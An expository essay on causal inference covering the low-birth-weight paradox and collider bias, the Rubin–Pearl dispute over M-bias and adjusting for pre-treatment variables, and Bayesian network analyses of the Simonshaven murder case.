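Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely to be born small and more likely to die in infancy. Yet among babies of low birth weight, meaning under 2,500 grams, smokers' babies die less often. In the United States in 1991, smokers' low-weight babies died at 0.79 times the rate of non-smokers' low-weight babies. Jacob Yerushalmy of the University of California, Berkeley, described this pattern in the 1960s. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* reports that smokers' babies had a lower death rate in the first weeks of life if they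 weighed less than about 3,000 grams, and a higher one if they weighed more.

### A benefit of smoking, or a shifted curve

Smoking probably doesn't help small babies survive. Yerushalmy thought his figures were a reason to doubt that smoking harms the fetus at all, but researchers later found the same crossover when they compared twins with single babies, older mothers with younger ones, and mothers who had high blood pressure with mothers who didn't. It is hard to believe that being a twin, having a mother with high blood pressure and having a mother who smokes all protect small babies.

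Allen Wilcox and his colleague Russell proposed that smoking shifts the whole curve relating birth weight to mortality. Suppose smoking takes 200 grams off every baby but doesn't change any baby's risk of dying. A baby who would have weighed 2,600 grams now weighs 2,400 grams but still has the risk of a 2,600-gram baby. So among babies who weigh 2,400 grams, smokers' babies will die less often than non-smokers' babies. If smoking also raises every baby's risk somewhat, smokers' babies will die more often overall, and the curves for the two groups can cross.

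On this view, birth weight might not cause deaths, at least among babies of roughly normal weight. That would matter for policy, because the United States has tried to reduce infant mortality by preventing low birth weight. If low weight doesn't kill babies, something else must make them both small and more likely to die. Basso, Wilcox and Weinberg (2006), in *Birth weight and mortality*, examined what such hidden causes would have to be like.

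### Birth weight as a collider

In the same year, Sonia Hernández-Díaz, Enrique Schisterman and Miguel Hernán published a causal graph of the puzzle. In its simplest form it has these paths:

smoking → birth weight ← birth defects → death

smoking → death

Birth defects stand for any unmeasured cause that makes babies small and also endangers them. Birth weight is a collider, like the bell that rings when two coins match. If a small baby's mother smoked, that may explain the baby's size. If she didn't, there must be another cause, which may be much more dangerous.

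Suppose that 2% of all babies have a defect that always makes them small and kills half of them. Among the other babies, 5% are small if the mother doesn't smoke and 20% if she does. Their death rate is 1% if the mother doesn't smoke and 2% if she does, whatever their weight.

| Per 10,000 births | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with a defect (all small) | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 100 | 100 |
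| Small babies without a defect | 490 | 1,960 |
| Deaths among them | 5 | 39 |
| Mortality of all small babies | 15% | 6% |
| Mortality of all babies | 2% | 3% |

In this example, smoking doubles the risk for babies without a defect and doesn't change it for babies with one. But smoking also makes many fairly healthy babies small, so only 9% of smokers' small babies have a defect, compared with 29% of non-smokers'.

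Yerushalmy's own data contained a sign of this. *Causation, Collision, and Confusion*, a notebook by Allen Downey, gives Yerushalmy's 1971 figures for birth defects among small babies: 147 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 72 per 1,000 for smokers. Smoking could also produce this difference if it prevented defects, and ruling that out would require comparing defects among all babies, not just the small ones.

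The graph also implies that a researcher who wants the total effect of smoking should leave birth weight out of the analysis, because adjusting for it creates a misleading association between smoking and defects. Finding out what smoking does apart from its effect on weight requires data on the hidden causes too. In the example, comparing only small babies without defects gives the right answer, 1% against 2%.

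### How much the graph explains

The graph shows that the reversal can occur even if smoking has no benefit, but not that it will occur. If only one baby in 1,000 had a defect and the rest of the example stayed the same, 2.0% of small babies would die if their mothers didn't smoke and 2.2% if they did. With 24 defects per 10,000 births, the death rate for smokers' small babies would be 0.79 times the rate for nonsmokers', as in the American data. Many other combinations of how common and how deadly the defects are would give the same ratio, so the match is not evidence for this one.

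Records of smoking, weight and death can't rule out a real benefit either. If there were no hidden causes, and smoking cut the mortality of small babies from 15% to 6% but raised that of larger babies from 1% to 2%, the records would look just like those in the example. People who reject this explanation do so because of what they know about smoking and birth defects.

Wilcox then worked with Hernández-Díaz and Schisterman, who had drawn the graph, to compare their two methods in *From causal diagrams to birth weight-specific curves of infant mortality* (2008). They agreed that Wilcox's curves express the associations in numbers, while the graphs supply a set of plausible explanations. They thought using both could help researchers discuss the underlying biology.

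Gage, Fang and colleagues (2010), in *Racial disparities in infant mortality*, set out three graphs that Hernández-Díaz and her co-authors considered plausible. All three have arrows from smoking, or some other source of stress, to both weight and death. They explain the high mortality of very small and very large babies in different ways:

- *Interaction*: weight affects mortality, and does so differently in smokers' babies. Hernández-Díaz and her co-authors thought this the least likely, because the interaction would have to be complicated.
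- *Weight and hidden causes*: weight affects mortality, and unmeasured causes affect both.
- *Hidden causes only*: unmeasured causes affect both weight and mortality, but weight has no effect on mortality. This is Wilcox's hypothesis.

The reversal does not help distinguish between the last two. In the example, if low weight killed an extra 1% of the small babies without defects, the mortality of small babies would be 16% for non-smokers and 7% for smokers, so the reversal would remain. The graphs therefore moved the dispute to a single arrow, from birth weight to death. There is little sign that they changed Wilcox's mind, since he already doubted that weight caused deaths and was studying hidden causes when the first graph appeared.

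Gage and colleagues tried to test the arrow with data on 2.6 million American births in 2001. They studied race instead of smoking, treating it as a stand-in for stresses and other differences, some of them unobserved. Black babies were lighter than white babies on average and about twice as likely to die, but among the smallest babies, Black babies had a higher survival rate. The researchers' statistical model divides babies into a "normal" group and a "compromised" group, each with its own bell curve of weights and its own mortality curve.

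As Wilcox would have expected, Gage and colleagues found no sign that differences in weight contributed to the difference in mortality in the normal group. In the compromised group, weight did seem to contribute, so different graphs may be right for different babies. But Gage and colleagues assumed from the start that hidden causes, not weight, explain the shape of the mortality curve within each group. Someone who thinks low weight itself kills babies could reject that assumption.

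The paradox appeared only in the compromised group, and the researchers suspected that deaths before birth caused it. If more of the frailest Black fetuses die in the womb, the Black babies who are born will be hardier on average. After correcting for this, Gage and colleagues estimated that the true difference in mortality could be three- or fourfold.

### Births or fetuses

Other epidemiologists think the apparent advantage comes from counting only births. The usual death rate for babies born in the 28th week of pregnancy is the number who die divided by the number born that week. The alternative divides the same deaths by the number of fetuses that could have been born or died that week, including those who stay in the womb.

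Joseph (2019), in *Towards a unified perinatal theory*, calculated both rates for 47.6 million American births between 2004 and 2015. The deaths include stillbirths and deaths soon after birth. For single babies whose mothers had neither high blood pressure nor diabetes, the two rates move in opposite directions as pregnancy goes on:

| Week of pregnancy | Births | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 births | Deaths per 1,000 fetuses at risk for a week |
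|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 52,454 | 9,390 | 179 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 9,897,310 | 11,002 | 1.11 | 1.36 |

Whether the paradox appears also depends on this choice. When deaths were counted per birth, babies of mothers with high blood pressure had a lower death rate than other babies if they were born early, and a higher one if they were born late. When deaths were counted per fetus, their death rate was higher in every week. Joseph attributed the crossover to how quickly births increase from week to week. Among mothers with high blood pressure, births increase faster early on and deaths do not keep pace, so deaths per birth fall sharply.

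Joseph's analysis concerned weeks of pregnancy and high blood pressure, but the same change, dividing by all births instead of small births, removes the reversal in the invented example about smoking. Deaths of small babies are then 105 per 10,000 births for non-smokers and 139 for smokers. In both cases, the risk factor adds fairly healthy babies to the group born small or early, which makes the group's death rate look better.

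The two explanations are therefore compatible, although their supporters present them as different theories. They suit different questions. A doctor treating a baby born at 28 weeks needs to know how often such babies die, while a doctor advising a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant needs to know the risk to the fetus. Counting fetuses makes the crossover disappear, but it doesn't explain why the earliest babies are so likely to die or show whether being born early or small is itself the cause.

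### "The tale wagged by the DAG"

In 2016 the epidemiologists Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith published "The tale wagged by the DAG", an attack on the influence of causal graphs in their field. They argued that an approach to causation based on these graphs, and on comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, had become dominant enough to limit the questions epidemiologists asked. *In Defense of DAGs* (2017), a reply by Darren Dahly, reports that Krieger and Davey Smith's search for articles on causal inference in epidemiology found 558, none from before 1990 and half from after 2010.

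The birth-weight paradox was one of their three examples. They called the graph-based explanation incorrect and preferred another, in which small babies of non-smokers have suffered much worse harm in the womb than smoking would have caused. They suggested random genetic accidents around the time of conception as a cause of this harm.

Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, answered that these explanations were almost the same, because a genetic accident that makes a baby both small and likely to die is one of the unmeasured causes already in the graph. They agreed that drawing a possible bias doesn't show that it exists or is large enough to produce the paradox, but pointed out that several researchers had since investigated whether unmeasured causes of a plausible strength could do so.

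In *FACEing reality* (2017), Krieger and Davey Smith replied that this account ignored the history. In their view, researchers had first used the graph to explain the paradox away as a product of the method, when they should have investigated the biology. They praised a 2014 review by Tyler VanderWeele for recognising that similar graphs can represent different causal stories. Daniel and colleagues had quoted the same review's description of how the collider works, which suggests that malnutrition or a birth defect might be the hidden cause.

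So both sides accepted that small babies of non-smokers often have something worse wrong with them than small babies of smokers do. Their remaining disagreement was largely over the word "explanation". Daniel and colleagues thought the graph explained the paradox by showing how it could arise without any benefit from smoking, while Krieger and Davey Smith wanted to know what had actually happened to the babies.

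They disagreed more substantially about pellagra, a disease once common in American prisons and orphanages. It is caused by a lack of vitamin B3, but early researchers blamed germs or contaminated food. Daniel and colleagues drew one graph containing all the rival explanations and said that data could then show which path was responsible. Krieger and Davey Smith objected that nobody would have drawn this graph at the time, because the vitamin was the variable everyone was missing. "A DAG won't make a researcher see the gaps", they wrote.

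Daniel and colleagues had already accepted that a graph can't show which variables its author has left out. Pearl (2018), in *Comments on "The Tale Wagged by the DAG"*, argued that this is true of every scientific model and is no reason to criticise graphs in particular. He thought graphs had the advantage that researchers can easily add a variable once they learn of it. This is a good defence of graphs as a way to record knowledge, but it doesn't address the worry that researchers who spend their time on graphs will be slower to look for missing variables.

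Their last example was racism. Krieger and Davey Smith were alarmed by claims that race cannot be a cause of ill health because nobody can change a person's race. They thought the relevant cause was racism, which people can change. Daniel and colleagues agreed, and said that epidemiologists rarely need to ask what would have happened if a person had been another race. They proposed studying the effects of how others perceive a person's race. Krieger and Davey Smith found this far too narrow, because racism also affects the wealth and neighbourhoods that children are born into, before anyone perceives their race. Both sides would put racism in the graph, but they disagree about what the variable should include.

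Each side made some concessions. Krieger and Davey Smith wrote that graphs "can often be useful", and Krieger had worked on a study of racial inequalities that used the kind of reasoning they were criticising. They complained that many published graphs reflect little knowledge of the subject, are presented without rival graphs that fit the same data, and don't account for measurement error. In his reply to their 2016 article, VanderWeele accepted that the approach is poorly suited to questions about wars or social movements, and that they might be getting less attention as a result. Pearl conceded much less. He attributed the critics' discomfort to how quickly epidemiology had adopted its new tools, and expected it to pass as researchers became familiar with them.

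### Changes in practice

The 2006 paper advised researchers not to adjust for birth weight without first stating what causal question they were asking and what they assumed about the biology. Some later studies also calculate how much a hidden cause could distort their results. *Mediating roles of preterm birth and restricted fetal growth*, a Danish study of how mothers' education affects infant mortality, considered an unmeasured factor that makes babies more likely to be born small or early and more likely to die. The researchers recalculated their results assuming that this factor multiplied the risk of death by 1.5, and then by 2.5.

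In one version, they assumed that among normal-sized babies born at term, the factor was present in 20% of those whose mothers had little education and 40% of those whose mothers had a lot. A collider would produce this kind of difference, because a baby who is of normal size despite one risk factor is less likely to have had another.

Epidemiologists have also applied the idea to other puzzles, such as why smokers seem less likely than other women to develop high blood pressure in pregnancy. *Addressing the smoking-hypertension paradox in pregnancy* concludes that collider bias probably explains this pattern in its sample of American mothers, possibly because some pregnancies end before high blood pressure has had time to appear.

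Causal graphs are now a standard method in epidemiology. *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, Vanessa Didelez's chapter for the third edition of the *Handbook of Epidemiology*, lists them among its main topics. The argument over how well epidemiologists use them has continued, and *Directed Acyclic Graphs as Conceptual and Analytical Tools* (Ellison and Rhoma, 2024) reviews both advances and setbacks.

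Researchers have been slower to agree about the paradox itself. *Problems and Paradoxes in Perinatal Epidemiology* (2014), a session at the World Congress of Epidemiology, considered several explanations based on different causal frameworks. Five years later, Joseph wrote that there was still no consensus on theory, and none is known to have emerged by 2026. The open questions are which hidden causes matter most, how strong they are, and whether low birth weight is itself a cause of death.

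## Whether to adjust for every measured variable

Statisticians have long warned against adjusting for anything that a treatment might have changed. A "treatment" is anything whose effect a researcher wants to know, such as smoking, which changes birth weight. Many statisticians saw no such danger in variables that describe people before treatment, such as age or income. Paul Rosenbaum wrote in a textbook that there is "no reason to avoid adjustment" for these. Between 2007 and 2009, Donald Rubin defended this advice in *Statistics in Medicine*, and Judea Pearl and others used a causal graph to argue against it.

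### Shrier's question

Rubin's 2007 paper compared randomised trials with observational studies, in which researchers don't decide who gets the treatment. Random assignment tends to produce two groups that are alike in every respect, measured or not. Rubin wanted observational researchers to imitate this by balancing the two groups on everything they had measured. His method compares treated and untreated people with similar propensity scores. A person's propensity score is their probability of getting the treatment, given all their measured characteristics. In a related paper, Rubin (2008) worried about having too few variables rather than too many, and warned that researchers will often have to reject a data set because it lacks important ones.

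In 2008 Ian Shrier wrote to the journal to ask whether this method could increase bias, even with unlimited data. He had in mind a graph known as the M-structure, because its arrows form a letter M if one draws U and W above the other variables:

X ← U → M ← W → Y

X is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and M is a variable that researchers measured before the treatment. Nobody has measured U or W. If X has no effect on Y, the only path between X and Y runs through M, which blocks it because M is a collider. A simple comparison of treated and untreated people then correctly finds no effect. Adjusting for M opens the path and makes X and Y appear related. Statisticians call this error M-bias.

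Sjölander (2009) pointed out in *Propensity scores and M‐structures* that Rubin's reply explained how to use propensity scores but did not discuss Shrier's question. According to Pearl, Rubin wrote that the example puzzled him and that he did not find graphs "helpful to clear thinking about the estimation of causal effects".

Shrier, Sjölander and Pearl then each sent a letter explaining that the answer was yes. Sjölander used notation consistent with Rosenbaum and Rubin's, so Rubin could have checked the argument in his own terms. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, added that propensity scores can't make up for a bad choice of variables. With enough data, propensity scores give the same bias as directly comparing people who are alike on those variables. To choose variables well, researchers need to know something about what causes what, including causes they haven't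 measured.

### The size of the bias

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out how large M-bias is when every relationship is linear. Rescale each variable so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and let a, b, c and d be the strengths of the four arrows:

X = aU + noise

M = bU + cW + noise

Y = dW + noise

Multiplying strengths along the graph gives the correlations. The correlation of X with M is ab, and that of M with Y is cd. X and Y are uncorrelated because U and W are independent. To adjust for M, a researcher finds the line that best predicts Y from X and M together. The standard formula for the apparent effect of X is

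[r(X,Y) − r(X,M) × r(M,Y)] / [1 − r(X,M)²] = −abcd / (1 − a²b²)

where r stands for correlation. The true effect is zero, so all of this is bias. It is negative if all four strengths are positive, because among people with the same M, those with a high U tend to have a low W.

| Strength of each arrow | False effect of X on Y | Share of M's variance due to U and W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.002 | 8% |
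| 0.3 | −0.008 | 18% |
| 0.5 | −0.067 | 50% |
| 0.7 | −0.32 | 98% |

The same error appears if X does affect Y. If the true effect is 0.1, adjusting for M gives an estimate of about 0.092 when the strengths are 0.3 and about 0.033 when they are 0.5. At 0.7 the estimate is −0.22, which has the wrong sign. The graph is therefore enough to answer Shrier's question of whether adjustment can add bias, but whether the bias matters depends on the strengths.

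### Seat belts and smoking

In his 2009 answer, Rubin dismissed all three letters as "based on an unprincipled and confused theoretical perspective". He agreed that two independent variables can become dependent after conditioning on a third, but said this was nothing new. He argued that the Bayesian approach requires researchers to condition on everything they observe, and that leaving out some measured variables is "neither Bayesian nor scientifically sound". He gave gender as an example of a variable it would be silly to ignore.

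Rubin also argued, in a passage quoted by Ding and Miratrix, that "typically, the more conditional an assumption, the more generally acceptable it is". For example, it is easier to believe that smokers and non-smokers are comparable if they are alike in many respects. He thought M-bias was rare and compared it to "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its point".

Pearl wrote a rejoinder in May 2009 but never published it in a journal. The manuscript carries a warning that it "may spoil the youth". He replied that gender is a poor test, because in most studies nothing else in the graph causes it, so it can't be a collider. He found a better example in Rubin's own 2007 paper, which lists the variables Rubin used to study smoking for the US tobacco litigation. The first is seat-belt use. Wearing a seat belt doesn't cause smoking or lung disease, but it does reflect a person's attitudes,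 some of which may affect smoking and others lung disease:

smoking ← attitude to social norms → seat-belt use ← attitude to health and safety → lung disease

If the two attitudes are independent, this is an M-structure, and adjusting for seat-belt use creates a false association between smoking and lung disease. Pearl thought that home ownership, club membership and several other variables on Rubin's list could cause the same problem.

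He conceded that a pure M-structure may be rare. But any variable that is associated with both treatment and outcome without causing either may be part of one, and adjusting for it could then increase or decrease the total bias. He also denied that M-bias requires a delicate coincidence, since it follows from the arrows whatever their strengths. This only partly answers Rubin, who could reply that the absence of other arrows is itself the coincidence.

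Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "condition". Pearl agreed that anyone predicting whether a person smokes should use the fact that the person wears a seat belt. A Bayesian can also keep the seat-belt data when estimating the effect of smoking, by building a model that includes the two unmeasured attitudes and assumes they are independent. This model gives the right answer, but only because it contains the same causal assumptions as Pearl's graph. Adding seat-belt use to a propensity score also conditions on it, but gives the wrong answer if those assumptions hold.

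Pearl reported that when he told other authors who used propensity scores about the problem, all but "a few hard-liners" thanked him. He was not a neutral witness, but his report suggests that the argument persuaded some people in private. There is no sign that it persuaded Rubin, who objected to the use of graphs as well as to the conclusion.

### A statistician who couldn't read the graph

Pearl sent the rejoinder to Andrew Gelman, a statistician and former student of Rubin's, and encouraged him to discuss it on his blog. In *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*, Gelman (2009) wrote that ideas such as the collider of an M-structure "remain completely opaque" to him, and that he would probably be a better statistician if he understood them.

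Gelman guessed that Pearl was thinking of a study with several problems that happen to cancel out, so that fixing one makes the estimate worse. He believed this could happen but was wary of making it a principle. His reconstruction differs from the argument in the graph, because in an M-structure the simple comparison is already correct and there are no problems to cancel out.

In the comments, Pearl tried an example that he meant to be free of any dispute about methods. Two fair coins are tossed, and a bell rings if either lands heads. He asked whether someone estimating the effect of one coin on the other should take the bell into account. The next day, in *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference*, Gelman replied that the example didn't seem to fit Rubin's framework at all, because in that framework decisions have causal effects and outcomes don't.

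Gelman also doubts any graph whose conclusion depends on a link being exactly zero, because he thinks that in the social and environmental problems he works on, everything affects everything else at least slightly. M-bias appears in its pure form only if U and W are unrelated and M affects neither X nor Y. Joseph Delaney, a commenter who used causal graphs in his own papers, had a similar doubt, saying that examples of M-bias typically lack serious candidates for the two hidden causes.

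The exchange changed some of what Gelman said. He agreed with Pearl that he had been sloppy about variables that lie between a treatment and its outcome, and he recommended that everyone, including Rubin, write models as directed graphs and explain what the links mean. But he didn't retract his stated preference for adjusting for every pre-treatment variable he could. He doubted that a competition between the two approaches on real data would be conclusive, because different statisticians do well with different methods. Pearl thought the matter was purely mathematical, with "no more room for difference of opinion".

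### How often adjusting makes things worse

Ding and Miratrix accepted Pearl's graph but argued that M-bias is usually small in practice, since it is roughly the product of four strengths, a, b, c and d, that are each below one. For cases where a = b and c = d, they offered a rule of thumb that the bias is less than one twentieth of the smaller of a and c. They said this holds for almost all combinations of strengths below 0.5, but by their formula it holds for only about 82% of them. If all four strengths are equal, the rule fails when they exceed about 0.37. At 0.5, the bias is 0.067, while the rule's limit is 0.025.

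Their better argument is that small changes to the graph can make adjusting the safer choice. The table shows what their formulas give if X has no effect on Y and every arrow has a strength of 0.3. Where U and W are correlated, the correlation is also 0.3.

| Graph | False effect without adjusting for M | False effect after adjusting for M |
|---|---|---|
| Pure M-structure | 0 | −0.008 |
| M also affects X and Y | 0.144 | −0.010 |
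| W also affects X | 0.090 | 0.076 |
| U and W are correlated, and both raise M | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| U and W are correlated, but one raises M and the other lowers it | 0.027 | 0.031 |

The seat-belt example probably isn't a pure M-structure. Ding and Miratrix pointed out that a person's attitude to health is likely to affect whether they smoke, as in the third row. Income and family background may also influence both attitudes, as in the fourth row. Pearl had acknowledged that the attitudes might not be independent, but still advised caution. Ding and Miratrix concluded that adjusting was better in both cases, unless the correlations were extremely strong.

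They found similar weaknesses in three other published examples. One concerned whether a type of antidepressant causes lung cancer. In it, depression was the hidden cause of taking the drug, smoking was the hidden cause of cancer, and both affected the measured variable, coronary artery disease. But depression probably also affects whether people smoke. The researchers who proposed this example had simulated 178 versions of it and found that M-bias was usually small unless the hidden causes were very strongly associated with the measured variable.

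Ding and Miratrix also mapped which combinations of strengths favour adjusting. When M affects both treatment and outcome, adjusting was better in about 71% of the combinations they considered. This is weak evidence about real studies, because nobody knows how often each combination occurs.

In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, Pearl (2015) agreed with their analysis but rejected their conclusion that adjusting for everything is usually reasonable. He compared the bias that adjustment creates in a pure M-structure with the bias that it is meant to remove when U and W are correlated. If the path strengths and the correlation are 0.2 to 0.3, the first bias is about 20% to 30% of the second. If they are 0.6 to 0.7, it is about 69% to 92%. Pearl gave figures of up to 137%, which match the formula only if one forgets to square a term. Even the corrected figures support his point that the two biases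 can be similar in size.

He also objected that Ding and Miratrix had paid too little attention to cases like the last row of the table, where adjusting adds to the existing bias. He saw no reason to think such cases are less common than those where the two biases partly cancel. Researchers should therefore decide case by case which variables to adjust for.

In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment* (2015), Ding and Miratrix answered that it is fairer to compare adjusting and not adjusting within the same graph. By that standard, adjusting does only moderate harm in the last row. They estimated that it increases the bias by about 17% when all the strengths are 0.2, though their formula gives about 13%. They accepted that negative correlations are common, but the last row requires two hidden causes that tend to occur together but push M in opposite directions. They had found no published example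 of this. The seat belt example doesn't fit, because people who respect social norms probably also tend to care about their health, and both attitudes make them more likely to wear a seat belt.

By the end of this exchange, both sides agreed that adjusting causes bias in a pure M-structure. They also agreed that the bias can be large if the hidden causes almost completely determine M, and that adjusting can make an existing bias worse if those causes follow the pattern in the last row. Ding and Miratrix accepted that researchers should check for both dangers where possible, but they still favoured adjusting by default because they thought that "in an uncertain world, adjustment is more likely to help than hurt". The dispute had moved from whether the bias exists to how often these patterns occur in real studies, which researchers can't determine from a handful of published examples.

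### What researchers now advise

Recent teaching materials generally agree with Pearl on the principle. The 2024 version of Miguel Hernán and James Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* has a section on variables that "induce or amplify bias". *Chapter 18* (2026), a set of teaching notes based on the book, tells students to choose variables by causal reasoning, often with a graph, because a variable that helps predict the outcome may still add bias. The tutorial *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025) teaches readers to check whether adjusting for a collider would open a path.

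Older advice is still in use. *Bad Controls*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns about M-bias but notes that well-known econometrics texts, including one Rubin co-wrote in 2015, often recommend adjusting for pre-treatment variables associated with both treatment and outcome. It adds that researchers who match treated people with similar untreated people typically use every such variable they have.

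Editors of respiratory, sleep and critical care journals, led by David Lederer, have also advised authors to use causal graphs when deciding how to deal with confounding. In *Causal inference* (2019), ten years after his exchange with Pearl, Gelman praised several of the editors' other recommendations but was "less happy" with this one. He preferred to think of an observational study in terms of a hypothetical experiment.

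Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, treat M-bias as a case where a graph helps and Rubin's approach has difficulty. They accept that earlier studies suggest M-bias is seldom serious unless the relationships are strong and non-linear. Their extreme example uses two hidden, biased coins and a measured variable that records whether they differ. The treatment raises the chance of the outcome by 16 percentage points, but a researcher who adjusts for the measured variable will find an increase of only about 6 points.

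They also point out that researchers can condition on a collider by choosing whom to study, even if they adjust for nothing. One study of whether very premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes included only mothers without diabetes. A mother's social circumstances may affect both her own diabetes and the chance of a premature birth, while her genes may affect both her own diabetes and her child's. Leaving out diabetic mothers could therefore create M-bias.

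For researchers who can't draw the whole graph, Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proposed adjusting for every measured variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. This rule would exclude seat-belt use, and following it requires much less knowledge than drawing a full graph. But Ding and Miratrix noted that when the real causes are unmeasured, a variable that merely reflects them may still be worth adjusting for. *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (2026), which still calls the question "a longstanding debate", suggests combining estimates from several sets of variables, such as one that leaves out every doubtful variable and another that includes them all.

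The original opponents did not reach agreement. In October 2022 *Observational Studies* published interviews about causation with Rubin, Pearl and two other researchers. Shrier, whose letter had started the argument about M-bias, interviewed Pearl. Introducing a reprint of that interview in *Causal Inference*, Pearl (2022) wrote that he still had "fundamental disagreements" with the other three interviewees.

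## Bayesian networks in criminal cases

Rubin's tobacco litigation work used data on many smokers, but a criminal court has to decide what one person did on one occasion. It must combine witness testimony, physical traces and suspicious behaviour, and people can disagree about how much each adds. In 1991 Ward Edwards predicted that trial lawyers would routinely use Bayesian networks to combine such evidence within two or three years. In *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (2018), Fenton, Neil and colleagues called that forecast far too optimistic and set out to show that a small group could quickly build a useful network of a real murder case.

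### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it if the defendant is guilty, divided by the probability of finding it if the defendant is innocent. It tells us how much to change the odds of guilt:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an example from Fenton and colleagues, DNA from a crime scene on an island of 10,000 people matches the defendant's. Someone who didn't leave the DNA has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, and whoever left it is certain to match, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. If nothing else sets the defendant apart from the other islanders, the probability that the DNA is the defendant's rises from 1 in 10,000 to only about 9%, because about ten other islanders would match too. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that the defendant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent because an innocent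 person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching.

With several pieces of evidence, the answer also depends on how they are related. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 100. Two witnesses then name the defendant, and their statements have likelihood ratios of 10 and 20. If the statements are independent, both given guilt and given innocence, we can multiply the ratios:

1/100 × 10 × 20 = 2/1, or a 67% probability of guilt

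The graph for this calculation is first statement ← guilt → second statement. But suppose the second witness had heard the first one's statement. The graph then needs another arrow, from the first statement to the second. The second witness would name a guilty defendant 80% of the time and an innocent one 4% of the time, which gives the ratio of 20. Once the first witness has named the defendant, however, the second would name an innocent defendant 40% of the time. The second statement now has a ratio of only 2:

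1/100 × 10 × 2 = 1/5, or a 17% probability of guilt

Adding the arrow makes the defendant probably innocent instead of probably guilty, although neither figure would justify a criminal conviction.

### The Simonshaven network

In 2011 a woman died violently in woods near the Dutch village of Simonshaven, where she had gone with her husband. Researchers call the couple by the pseudonyms Jenny and Ed Lourens. Ed said that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he woke to find Jenny dead. *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case* (Di Bello, 2019) lists the main evidence against him. He had Jenny's blood on his clothes and gunpowder residue on his hands, and he waited about forty minutes before seeking help. A witness saw a car like his near a pumping station where the current could have carried away a gun.

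A court convicted Ed of manslaughter. It then emerged that another man, whom the researchers call Perry, had killed three other women in the same area. Investigators found nothing to link Perry to Jenny's death, and he didn't quite match Ed's description of the attacker. The appeal court convicted Ed again.

*Editors' Review and Introduction* (Prakken, Bex and Mackor, 2020) introduces six analyses of this case and four commentaries on them, published together in *Topics in Cognitive Science*. The analysts worked from translated court documents, not the full case file, and mainly wanted to compare methods of reasoning rather than to find out who killed Jenny.

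Fenton and colleagues built their network in 24 to 26 hours of combined work. All four researchers used the same standard building blocks, which they call idioms. In one idiom, each piece of testimony has two parents, the fact it reports and the credibility of its source. If the source is credible, the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 99. Otherwise the ratio is 1, and the testimony doesn't change the odds. If a source who isn't credible is equally likely to say either thing, testimony from a witness with a 90% chance of being credible has a ratio of about 16. For Ed's associates, whom the researchers gave a 30% chance, the ratio is below 2.

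The starting probability of guilt depended mainly on how many people might have been in the woods, since any of them could have been the killer. The researchers then added the evidence in stages.

| Evidence added | Probability that Ed killed Jenny |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Ed had a motive and was physically capable | 21% |
| Associates said he owned that type of gun, and a witness saw a car at the pumping station | 53% |
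| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% |
| A witness saw the couple in their car when Ed said they were walking | 96% |
| Police found nobody in the bushes, but handled the scene badly | 80% |
| Evidence about Perry, and Ed's claim that a man in the bushes killed her | 46% |
| Perry didn't fit Ed's description | 74% |

The order of the evidence affects the size of each step but not the final figure. Fenton and colleagues used a 95% threshold for conviction, and their result was below that, although two courts had convicted Ed.

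They then tested how much the result depended on their judgements. Of the network's 99 adjustable probabilities, only seven could raise the probability of guilt above 95% if changed individually. For example, they had assumed that police who handled the scene badly would have a 50% chance of missing an attacker in the bushes. That chance would have to be below 8% to push the probability of guilt past 95%. But if the forensic evidence were worthless, the probability of guilt would fall to about 18%.

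The number of people in the woods mattered more than it appeared to in this test. Fenton and colleagues acknowledged that if there were known to be only ten, the probability of guilt would be just over 95%, and that a method they developed later would probably have led to a lower number than the one they used. They also left out some evidence, including testimony that the couple's relationship had recently improved. They used a single variable for a witness's honesty and accuracy, though an honest witness might have been too far away to see into the car.

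### Stories and arguments about the same evidence

*A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case* (van Koppen and Mackor, 2020) compares whole stories instead of calculating a probability. A good story is consistent, complete and detailed, and fits the evidence and what people know about the world. The story in which Ed killed Jenny better explains why she was hurt much worse than he was, and why he didn't call the police immediately. It is also a familiar story, since partners or former partners commit 52% of killings of women in the Netherlands. Jenny's blood on Ed's clothes doesn't help choose between the stories, because he was close to her in both.

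Prakken (2020), in *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case*, broke the case into arguments that support or attack one another. The main argument for guilt is that Ed had a motive, the means and the opportunity, that his guilt explains several observations, and that nobody else is a plausible attacker. An opposing argument holds that Perry is one. Prakken found that the argument for guilt was "defensible", which means that it survives on some reasonable ways of resolving the conflicts but not on others. Conviction was therefore not justified without further judgements about which arguments were stronger. The analysis identified three main issues:

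- whether the case for Perry as a plausible attacker is strong enough to defeat the case against him;
- whether the police searched properly for traces of another attacker;
- whether Ed's behaviour after the killing makes sense if Perry did it.

Bex (2020), in *The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case*, used arguments to test three stories in which the killer is Ed, Perry or an unknown robber. The story in which Ed was the killer held up best, partly because Ed had never answered some of the questions raised against him. Verheij (2020), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, used a logical model that ranks possible accounts of the case without needing specific probabilities. In this model, Ed's guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but Verheij was reconstructing the appeal court's reasoning, so the result does not independently support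 the conviction.

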